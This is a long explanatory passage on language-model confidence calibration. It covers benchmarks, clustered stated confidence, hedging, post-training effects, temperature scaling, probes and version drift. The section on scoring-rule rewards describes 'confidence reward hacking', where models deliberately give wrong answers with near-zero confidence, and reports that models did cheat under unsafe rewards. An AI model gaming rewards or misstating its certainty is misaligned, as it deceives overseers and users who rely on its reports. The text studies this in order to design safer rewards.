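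US life tables supply the true probability. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from $a$ to $i$. To die at 82, for example, a man of 80 must first survive ages 80 and 81. The researchers compare this probability with the stated one, so their results don't depend on how long any particular person lived.

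The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the models scored between 53% and 55%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48%, so differences in accuracy explain little of the difference in calibration. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six that the study classes as chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

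With a one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists found the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones in people in the 1970s, and call it the hard-easy effect. The effect was extreme in Claude Haiku 3. Its stated confidence barely moved from its average of 80% as difficulty rose, while its accuracy fell by about one point for every point of extra difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost one point.

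Some models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs were still lower than that of any chat model. Memorised tables therefore can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. But those models differ from the chat models in age, size and maker, so the study doesn't show that reasoning alone produced the advantage.

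The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. Suppose that stated confidence, $c$, responds only partly to the true chance of being right, $p$:

$$c = m + b(p-m), \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Here $m$ is the level at which stated confidence equals the true probability. Stated confidence is too high below $m$ and too low above it. On LifeEval, the true probability rose by 82.4 points between the hardest and easiest margins, while stated confidence rose by 46.3, so $b$ is about 0.56. A straight line between those two results puts $m$ at about 66%.

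A model can show this effect and still be calibrated overall. Model A from the first section states 0.90 for every reply, is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of 0. If a third of its questions are hard and it gets 70% of those and all of the easy ones right, it is overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Its problem is discrimination, because its stated confidence doesn't vary with difficulty. The chat models on LifeEval also had a calibration problem, since they stated 66.5% confidence on average and scored 52.8%. Michael and colleagues accept that noise can't explain everything, because a model may also lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing, and training on human preferences may reward a confident tone.

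An overconfidence figure therefore describes a model on a particular mix of questions. If the retailer's customers mostly ask about opening hours, the assistant may be underconfident overall. A correction based on those replies would raise its stated confidence, which would worsen its overconfidence in the rare warranty dispute.

### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models can't train on them. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require precise arithmetic. The third group asks for specific words from well-known books, and the last asks for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk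 in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better), and the worst score was 0.367. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The researchers call Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A useful baseline for each model is $a(1-a)$, the score it would have got by stating its overall accuracy, $a$, as its confidence on every question.

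| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
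| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score. Gemini was right more often, but Opus's stated confidence was more informative and improved its score by 0.079 over a constant confidence. This is some reason to prefer Opus's stated confidence to Gemini's, but not to call Opus the best calibrated of all. GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE, though its difference from Opus is well within the variation from run to run. The volunteer had the lowest ECE and the largest improvement over a constant confidence, but one person can't represent people in general.

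The comparison with a random guesser is also misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored worse than the guesser's 0.1875, but its stated confidence was informative, since stating 67% every time would have given it a worse score of 0.220. The guesser also states a constant, 25%, and its score is better than 0.220 only because $a(1-a)$ is smaller at 25% accuracy than at 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more informative than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was much worse than a constant. Flash-Lite is among the newest models tested, so a recent release does not guarantee good calibration.

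Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Some models declined to quote from books, apparently because of copyright, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, so part of its Brier score of 0.133 comes from this scoring rule rather than from anything the model stated.

### A few favourite numbers

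When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the available numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the numbers stated by chat models were multiples of 5, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68.4% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were right.

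Ties like these limit an operator's choice of threshold. If the retailer's assistant states a confidence of 100 for 68% of its replies, no threshold can separate the good replies in that group from the bad ones. The operator has to accept them all, review them all or review a random sample. This matters less to a team that reads only the lowest-ranked 2%, as long as enough of the errors have low stated confidence.

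Dai and Wang's figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile. The model's overall accuracy was 78%. If it stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers and 79% of those were right, then 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones had a stated confidence of 100. With so many wrong answers tied at the top score, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, yet the paper reports 0.79. The figures are averages over three datasets, which might explain part of the mismatch. Several studies have found that models favour a few numbers, but operators need to check the exact accuracy at each number on their own model's replies.

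Dai and Wang measured how well each model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for how well the model does the task. Every model did better with a scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is ideal. This may be because one step on the shorter scale equals five points on the longer one, so a model that prefers multiples of 5 loses no precision. When asked for a number from 0 to 73, every model still gave multiples of 5 in at least 71% of its responses. On a scale of 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of a model's responses fell clearly outside the range.

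### Confidence priors in reasoning models

Wang and colleagues describe the same clustering in reasoning models as a "confidence prior", meaning the spread of confidence values a model states before any training aimed at confidence. They gave three small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, a large set of maths questions and sampled ten responses to each. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was high for wrong answers as well as right ones.

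Rewarding a model for accurate confidence did not fully remove the clustering. In one method, the reward for a response is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability. But it learns only from numbers that it actually tries, and the pressure to state a number more often is proportional to how often the model already states it.

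Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 0.9 or 0.3. The expected penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. If the model already states 0.3 half the time, training pushes it towards 0.3 with a strength of 0.09, in the units of the paper's formula. If it states 0.3 only 2% of the time, the push is about 0.007, or one-thirteenth as strong. A model that hardly ever states low confidence is therefore slow to learn when it should.

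After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths questions than on an easier one, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. This hard-easy effect was more pronounced than on LifeEval. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the model had only changed which numbers it stated most often. In their tests on maths benchmarks, however, average AUROC rose from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82 after the same training. The numbers therefore ranked answers better, even though they stayed bunched together.

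### Rewording the question

A stable measure of confidence should give similar results however an evaluator asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five small Qwen2.5 models, using 15,000 model-question pairs. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. They had decided in advance that the rank correlation between any two formats should be at least 0.60. It was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

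In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that is truly 90% sure should therefore answer. But models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

These results probably overstate how fragile stated confidence is in larger models. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, so they varied too little to correlate strongly with any other format. Deciding whether to risk points is also a different task from giving a rating, so a mismatch between the two doesn't come from wording alone. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly identical requests for a number between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and found correlations between 0.84 and 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Stated confidence was far steadier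 in this test, though the wording also changed much less.

The wording of the confidence question deserves more care than the wording of the task. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. An operator who sets a confidence threshold of 80 with one prompt should therefore retest it after even a trivial-looking edit to that prompt.

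Ghosh and colleagues also show that stated confidence can look better than it is. After they recalibrated the labels against known results, the ECE on 842 questions was 0.033, half that of agreement across ten samples. But the models answered only 28% of those questions correctly, and most of the recalibrated scores were close to that average. Agreement across samples had twice the labels' resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

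### Hedging in the reply itself

Models also express doubt without being asked, in phrases such as "I think" or "this may vary". An operator might hope to use such hedging as a ready-made risk signal. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) checked whether it matches a model's internal uncertainty, testing seven models on maths, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step of the written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence in three ways: from token probabilities alone, from token probabilities combined with the model's hidden states, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when they sampled it again.

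The faithfulness of a step is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $D$ is how decisive the step sounds and $C$ is the estimated internal confidence. If a step sounds 0.9 decisive and its internal confidence is 0.6, its faithfulness is 0.7. This differs from calibration, because a step that is wrong, sounds certain and has high internal confidence counts as perfectly faithful.

Average scores for the two main models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, were between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how internal confidence was estimated. Correlations are more informative than these averages, because two quantities that both stay near 0.75 will be close together even if they are unrelated. Across whole reasoning traces, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities alone, but only 0.10 when it was estimated from repeated sampling.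 Whether the hedging looks faithful therefore depends heavily on which estimate the evaluator uses.

Decisive language was a poor guide to accuracy too. DeepSeek-R1-8B correctly answered 63% of competition maths problems but 6% of a set of expert-level questions, while its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

Training a model to reason can make it hedge more without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but both estimates of internal confidence rose slightly. The reasoning-trained version questioned and corrected itself more often, but this had little to do with how uncertain it was. Prompts that had helped other models match their wording to their internal confidence made almost no difference to the reasoning models.

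Gani and colleagues rated the reasoning that comes before the final reply, but customers usually see only the reply. The retailer's operator could still count hedging phrases in final replies and compare the counts with labels, which would take almost no effort. But a rule that sends every reply containing "I think" to a reviewer may mostly detect a model's style, and it would miss any wrong refund promise stated without hedging.

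## Why confidence is miscalibrated and how far it can be corrected

A language model's confidence, as measured by its token probabilities, is often well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training often makes the calibration worse. In pretraining, a developer trains a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer or that software marks as correct.

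### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model, $\hat p$, gives to real text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[-\log \hat p(x)\bigr]$$

The log loss used in training is, like the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probability. Suppose that, across similar contexts, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, but "Yes" comes next only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability of "Yes" to 0.6 would cut that to 0.673. Training should make such a simple improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this argument, but it covers calibration at a single threshold, so it is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE.

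In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from tokens to meanings. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where confidence is 70%, the model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, starting with the first token. This requires the model to predict its answer before it starts writing, which should be feasible when it answers directly but much harder when it reasons first.

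Their tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched this prediction. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The researchers fully prove only one of the three steps in their explanation, so their case depends heavily on these experiments.

A calibrated model can still make plenty of errors. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one. Their test of recognition consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{rec}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is its miscalibration, then the rate at which it writes errors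 is

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{rec}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Without any information about the birthday, a model can give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364 = 0.997$, which is what random guessing would produce. The model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the text it learned from, and $\delta$ would be large.

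Kalai and colleagues expect a model's error rate after pretraining on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

An operator could catch many of these errors, because a calibrated model would assign a probability of about 0.003 to its guess at a birthday. Errors in the training text itself are harder to catch. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a statement counts as a fact simply because it belongs to the modelled distribution of documents. The 2025 theory separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs assume error-free training text, so they leave out common myths. Even a well-calibrated model can give such myths a high probability.

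### What preference training changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) gives an early public example of post-training worsening calibration. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice letters with its accuracy. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was much less so after reinforcement learning.

In the preference training of that period, people compared replies and the developer rewarded the model for writing the kind they preferred. That reward does not require answers given a 70% probability to be right 70% of the time. Raters also have preferences unrelated to accuracy, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they favour responses that agree with them. If raters prefer one kind of reply 60% of the time, a model can get more reward by writing it every time, which moves its probabilities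 towards 1.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that an Anthropic assistant's probabilities looked very miscalibrated, although a simple correction fixed most of the problem. Later work found the same pattern more widely. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to the wording of a question than its base version. The damage from tuning varies between developers, though, and most of Mistral's tuned models did not show the polarisation that Müller and colleagues found.

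### Rewards that pay for guessing

Developers now also train models on maths, code and other tasks whose answers software can check. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Many benchmarks score answers the same way, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring makes guessing the best policy.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. Under accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If each error instead loses one point, the guess earns $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$ points on average, and the model should decline to answer. The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first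 answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right. Accuracy scoring gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, but with a one-point penalty per error, the first still gets 70 and the second gets only 52.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine had right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions and charging $t/(1-t)$ points per error. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

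$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 means nine. The paper lists a penalty of two points for 0.75, but its formula gives three.

Rewarding guesses need not make a model overconfident, since it could guess and admit that it was guessing. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, explains a further cause of distorted token probabilities. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and each is right that often. If the model samples its answer from those probabilities, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, but if it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026)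 also predicts that this reward will cause overconfidence.

The same reward does not directly affect stated confidence, because a right answer gets one point whether the stated confidence is 60% or 100%. High stated confidence must therefore have another source, such as patterns learned in earlier training.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they support the part about post-training with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which presents itself as a complement to their work, notes that they name two causes of invented answers but don't separate them empirically. The model may be unable to retrieve the fact, or it may have learned that declining to answer isn't rewarded. Developers can also use training rewards that differ from public benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues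 cite evidence that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose also depends on the calibration it is meant to encourage. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that estimates its chance of being right at 90% will answer, but if its real chance is 50%, it loses a point on average. They leave open whether existing models can follow such thresholds.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed database and a calculator could avoid them by answering the questions it covers and saying "I don't know" to the rest. But Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", while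 Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Temperature scaling divides raw scores by a constant, $T$, as in the sampling formula at the start, but the operator now chooses $T$ to make confidence match accuracy. For a single score $p$ that estimates whether a reply is right, the corrected score is

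$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. To fit it, the operator takes a set of labelled replies and picks the $T$ that minimises the average loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose half of the retailer's labelled replies have a score of 0.97 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have a score of 0.60 and 54% are right. Setting $T$ to 2.5 changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.54, and ECE falls from 0.115 to almost zero. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 also largely fixed their assistant's calibration on several tests, but they warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

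Temperature scaling leaves AUROC at 0.65 in the retailer's example, whatever the value of $T$. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number and then applying $\sigma$ preserves that order. A team that reviews the 200 lowest-scoring replies will therefore review the same 200 after scaling, so the correction helps only those who use the value of a score rather than its rank.

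With several options, though, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 0.82 on one question, with 0.06 for each of three rivals, and 0.80 on another, with 0.20 for a single rival. At $T=2.5$, the top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.64, so the second question now ranks higher. Such changes may raise or lower AUROC, and labels are needed to tell which.

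A single temperature also never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a group of replies that score 0.97 but are right 40% of the time. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant, can move scores across 0.5, but it still preserves their order as long as the slope is positive. Neither method can separate replies with identical scores. No temperature changes a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite, so an operator who wants to scale stated confidence first has to replace 100% with something like 99%.

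### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Developers can only improve the ranking by changing the signal, for example by rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately. Wang and colleagues tested the best-known version of this reward, $z-(c-z)^2$, from the previous section. It takes the usual reward, $z$, which is 1 or 0, and subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence, $c$.

A developer can't use the Brier penalty alone, because a model could then earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking". To avoid it, they require the best expected reward to rise with the chance of being right. The table applies several of their reward functions to a question on which the model's best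 answer has a 60% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0% earns about zero under all of them.

| Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Expected reward for the best answer with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | 0.60 |
| $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.24 |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.36 |
| $1-3(1-c)^2$ | $-3c^2$ | −0.12 |
| $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −0.07 |
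| $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0.23 |

A model does better by cheating wherever the last column is negative. The reward in the first row doesn't encourage cheating, but it is 0.60 whatever confidence the model states. Tripling the Brier penalty makes cheating the better strategy on any question the model has less than a two-thirds chance of getting right.

The table shows that whether a penalty is bounded doesn't determine whether it is safe. The tripled Brier penalty is bounded but still rewards cheating, while the reward in the last row is unbounded and, as Tan and colleagues prove, doesn't reward cheating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Brier penalty is safe because it is bounded, whereas a logarithmic penalty can be infinitely large. In experiments on practical datasets, Tan and colleagues found that models cheated selectively under unsafe rewards, while the safe rewards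 were resistant to cheating.

Safe rewards can still differ in which mistakes they penalize most. If the true chance is 60%, a model trained with the reward in the third row loses an average of 0.04 by stating either 40% or 80% instead of 60%. With the reward in the last row, it loses 0.038 by stating 40% and 0.077 by stating 80%. Compared with the other models, those that Tan and colleagues trained with lopsided rewards tended to lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence in the expected direction. An operator who cares more about missed errors than wasted reviews might prefer a model that leans towards underconfidence, but only if a fixed threshold decides what to review.

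*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for training models to forecast. Under all five, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate, but some rules respond mostly to changes in low probabilities and one responds mostly to changes near 50%. What a model learns in training may therefore depend on which rule is used.

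The reward can also be based on the probability a model assigns to an option, instead of a number it states. One such reward is $z - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen option. If an option has a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the average reward for choosing it is −0.2, so training lowers its probability. *SanSi* compared this method with ordinary supervised training and found that it gave a lower ECE in each of three runs (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), with similar accuracy. The gain is small, and *Narrow Decision Models* favors supervised training when the right option is known, because supervised training reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

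Models rarely try stating low confidence during this kind of training, so Wang and colleagues add a stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result, 1 or 0. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then train the model on an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target for every response, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones. The added stage improved calibration and discrimination for five confidence-training methods across 16 benchmarks and left accuracy about the same. Unlike temperature scaling, this training can improve how responses are ranked by confidence.

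Training a model to judge its own ability can damage that ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Training the models to imitate the correct decision left them with an average of only 33.7% of their original performance on maths. Reinforcement learning on the same decisions left that performance intact. It also usually produced the best decisions, with some exceptions for the larger models on science questions. An operator who trains a model to judge itself should therefore retest its ordinary answers afterwards.

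### Probes on internal states

A probe avoids that damage by reading the model instead of changing it. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that a developer trains to predict from those activations whether the answer will be right:

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(v \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the learned weights. Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, so operators generally can't use one on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

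Yang and colleagues compared a simple probe on an unchanged model with full training by reinforcement learning. They tested both on maths questions using macro F1, which averages performance over the two possible decisions and has a maximum of 1. On two small Qwen3 models, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.71, and reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. The probe apparently couldn't extract some of the useful information.

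*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what this kind of training teaches. The researchers trained each of 10 open-weight models, together with a linear probe, to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They measured accuracy as the probability a model gives to the right option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

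They then compared each prediction with another quantity, how concentrated the model's answers were:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

Across 38,581 test questions, the models' predictions moved from accuracy towards concentration as the questions became less similar to the training data. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed concentration more closely when the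 models were tested on science or medicine.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The model's accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its concentration is 0.88 in both cases, so a probe that follows concentration will give the two answers the same score. On the medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, even though its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

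A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so Yax and colleagues suggest that some confident errors may be undetectable from the model's internal states. A probe can still flag such errors on questions close to its training data by learning which topics the model does badly on. If the retailer's operator labels enough replies about warranties, a probe can learn to rate confident answers on that topic as less reliable, but that won't help with the first questions about a new loyalty scheme.

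The evidence is limited because Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning first, and a correlation with concentration doesn't prove that the models use it. A small test by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also suggests that stated confidence can add information. Two models made 17 errors on trivia questions, and every extra sample agreed with the wrong answer in 6 of them, yet stated confidence ranked the answers much better than agreement between samples did. With so few errors, the comparison could easily come out differently on other questions.

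### When the model or the questions change

Every correction so far depends on labelled answers from a particular model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* tests what happens when the model changes. The study used short factual questions to train confidence estimators on early pretraining versions of three open models and test them on later versions.

Most questions have the same result in every version, since a model usually keeps the common facts it has learned and may never learn the obscure ones. An outdated estimator can therefore look good. To expose it, the researchers also scored estimators only on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. These are the AUROC figures for the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, on trivia questions:

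| Source of confidence | All questions | Questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator trained on the later versions | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| Probability of the model's most likely answer, with equivalent wordings combined | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Estimator trained on earlier versions | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Earlier version's confidence, reused unchanged | 0.832 | 0.500 |

The reused confidence appears to work reasonably well across all questions, but it is no better than chance on those where the model's knowledge changed. The estimator trained on earlier versions did little better. It scored 0.688, below the 0.712 obtained by assuming that the later version is right. Training one estimator on several versions at once generally helped, though often only slightly.

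A separate model that judges the answers doesn't solve the problem either. One such judge, built on Qwen3-8B, nearly matched the best estimator on Olmo 3 7B but fell further behind on the two stronger models, whose answers it was less able to check. If operators use a small, cheap model to check a stronger one, the checks may become less useful each time they upgrade the stronger model.

These saved versions probably differ more than two releases of a commercial assistant do, so the drop after a typical update may be smaller. But an operator can't assume that, and a good AUROC on the usual questions won't reveal the problem. It is safer to label a new sample after each update and to include questions that the old and new versions answer differently.

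Confidence estimates can get worse on new kinds of questions even if the model stays the same. When the researchers moved their estimators from general knowledge to biomedical questions, performance fell to similarly low levels whether they had trained them on early or late versions. The correct answer can also change. If the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 and the assistant still answers 30 in every run, the assistant's token probabilities and stated confidence may stay as high as before, and a temperature fitted on last month's labels will still turn 0.97 into 0.80. The operator will find the error only by checking recent replies against the new policy.

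## Volatility across repeated answers to one prompt

An operator can measure volatility from several answers to the same prompt, without token probabilities, stated confidence or labelled replies. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to show why a model's answers vary when it guesses. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi will probably write "footballer" every time. After "John Smith is a", it has little relevant information, so it may name a different profession in each sample.

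Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call answers "confabulations" when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, to the same prompt.

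### Majority agreement

The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If $n_a$ of $M$ samples give answer $a$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \max_a \frac{n_a}{M}$$

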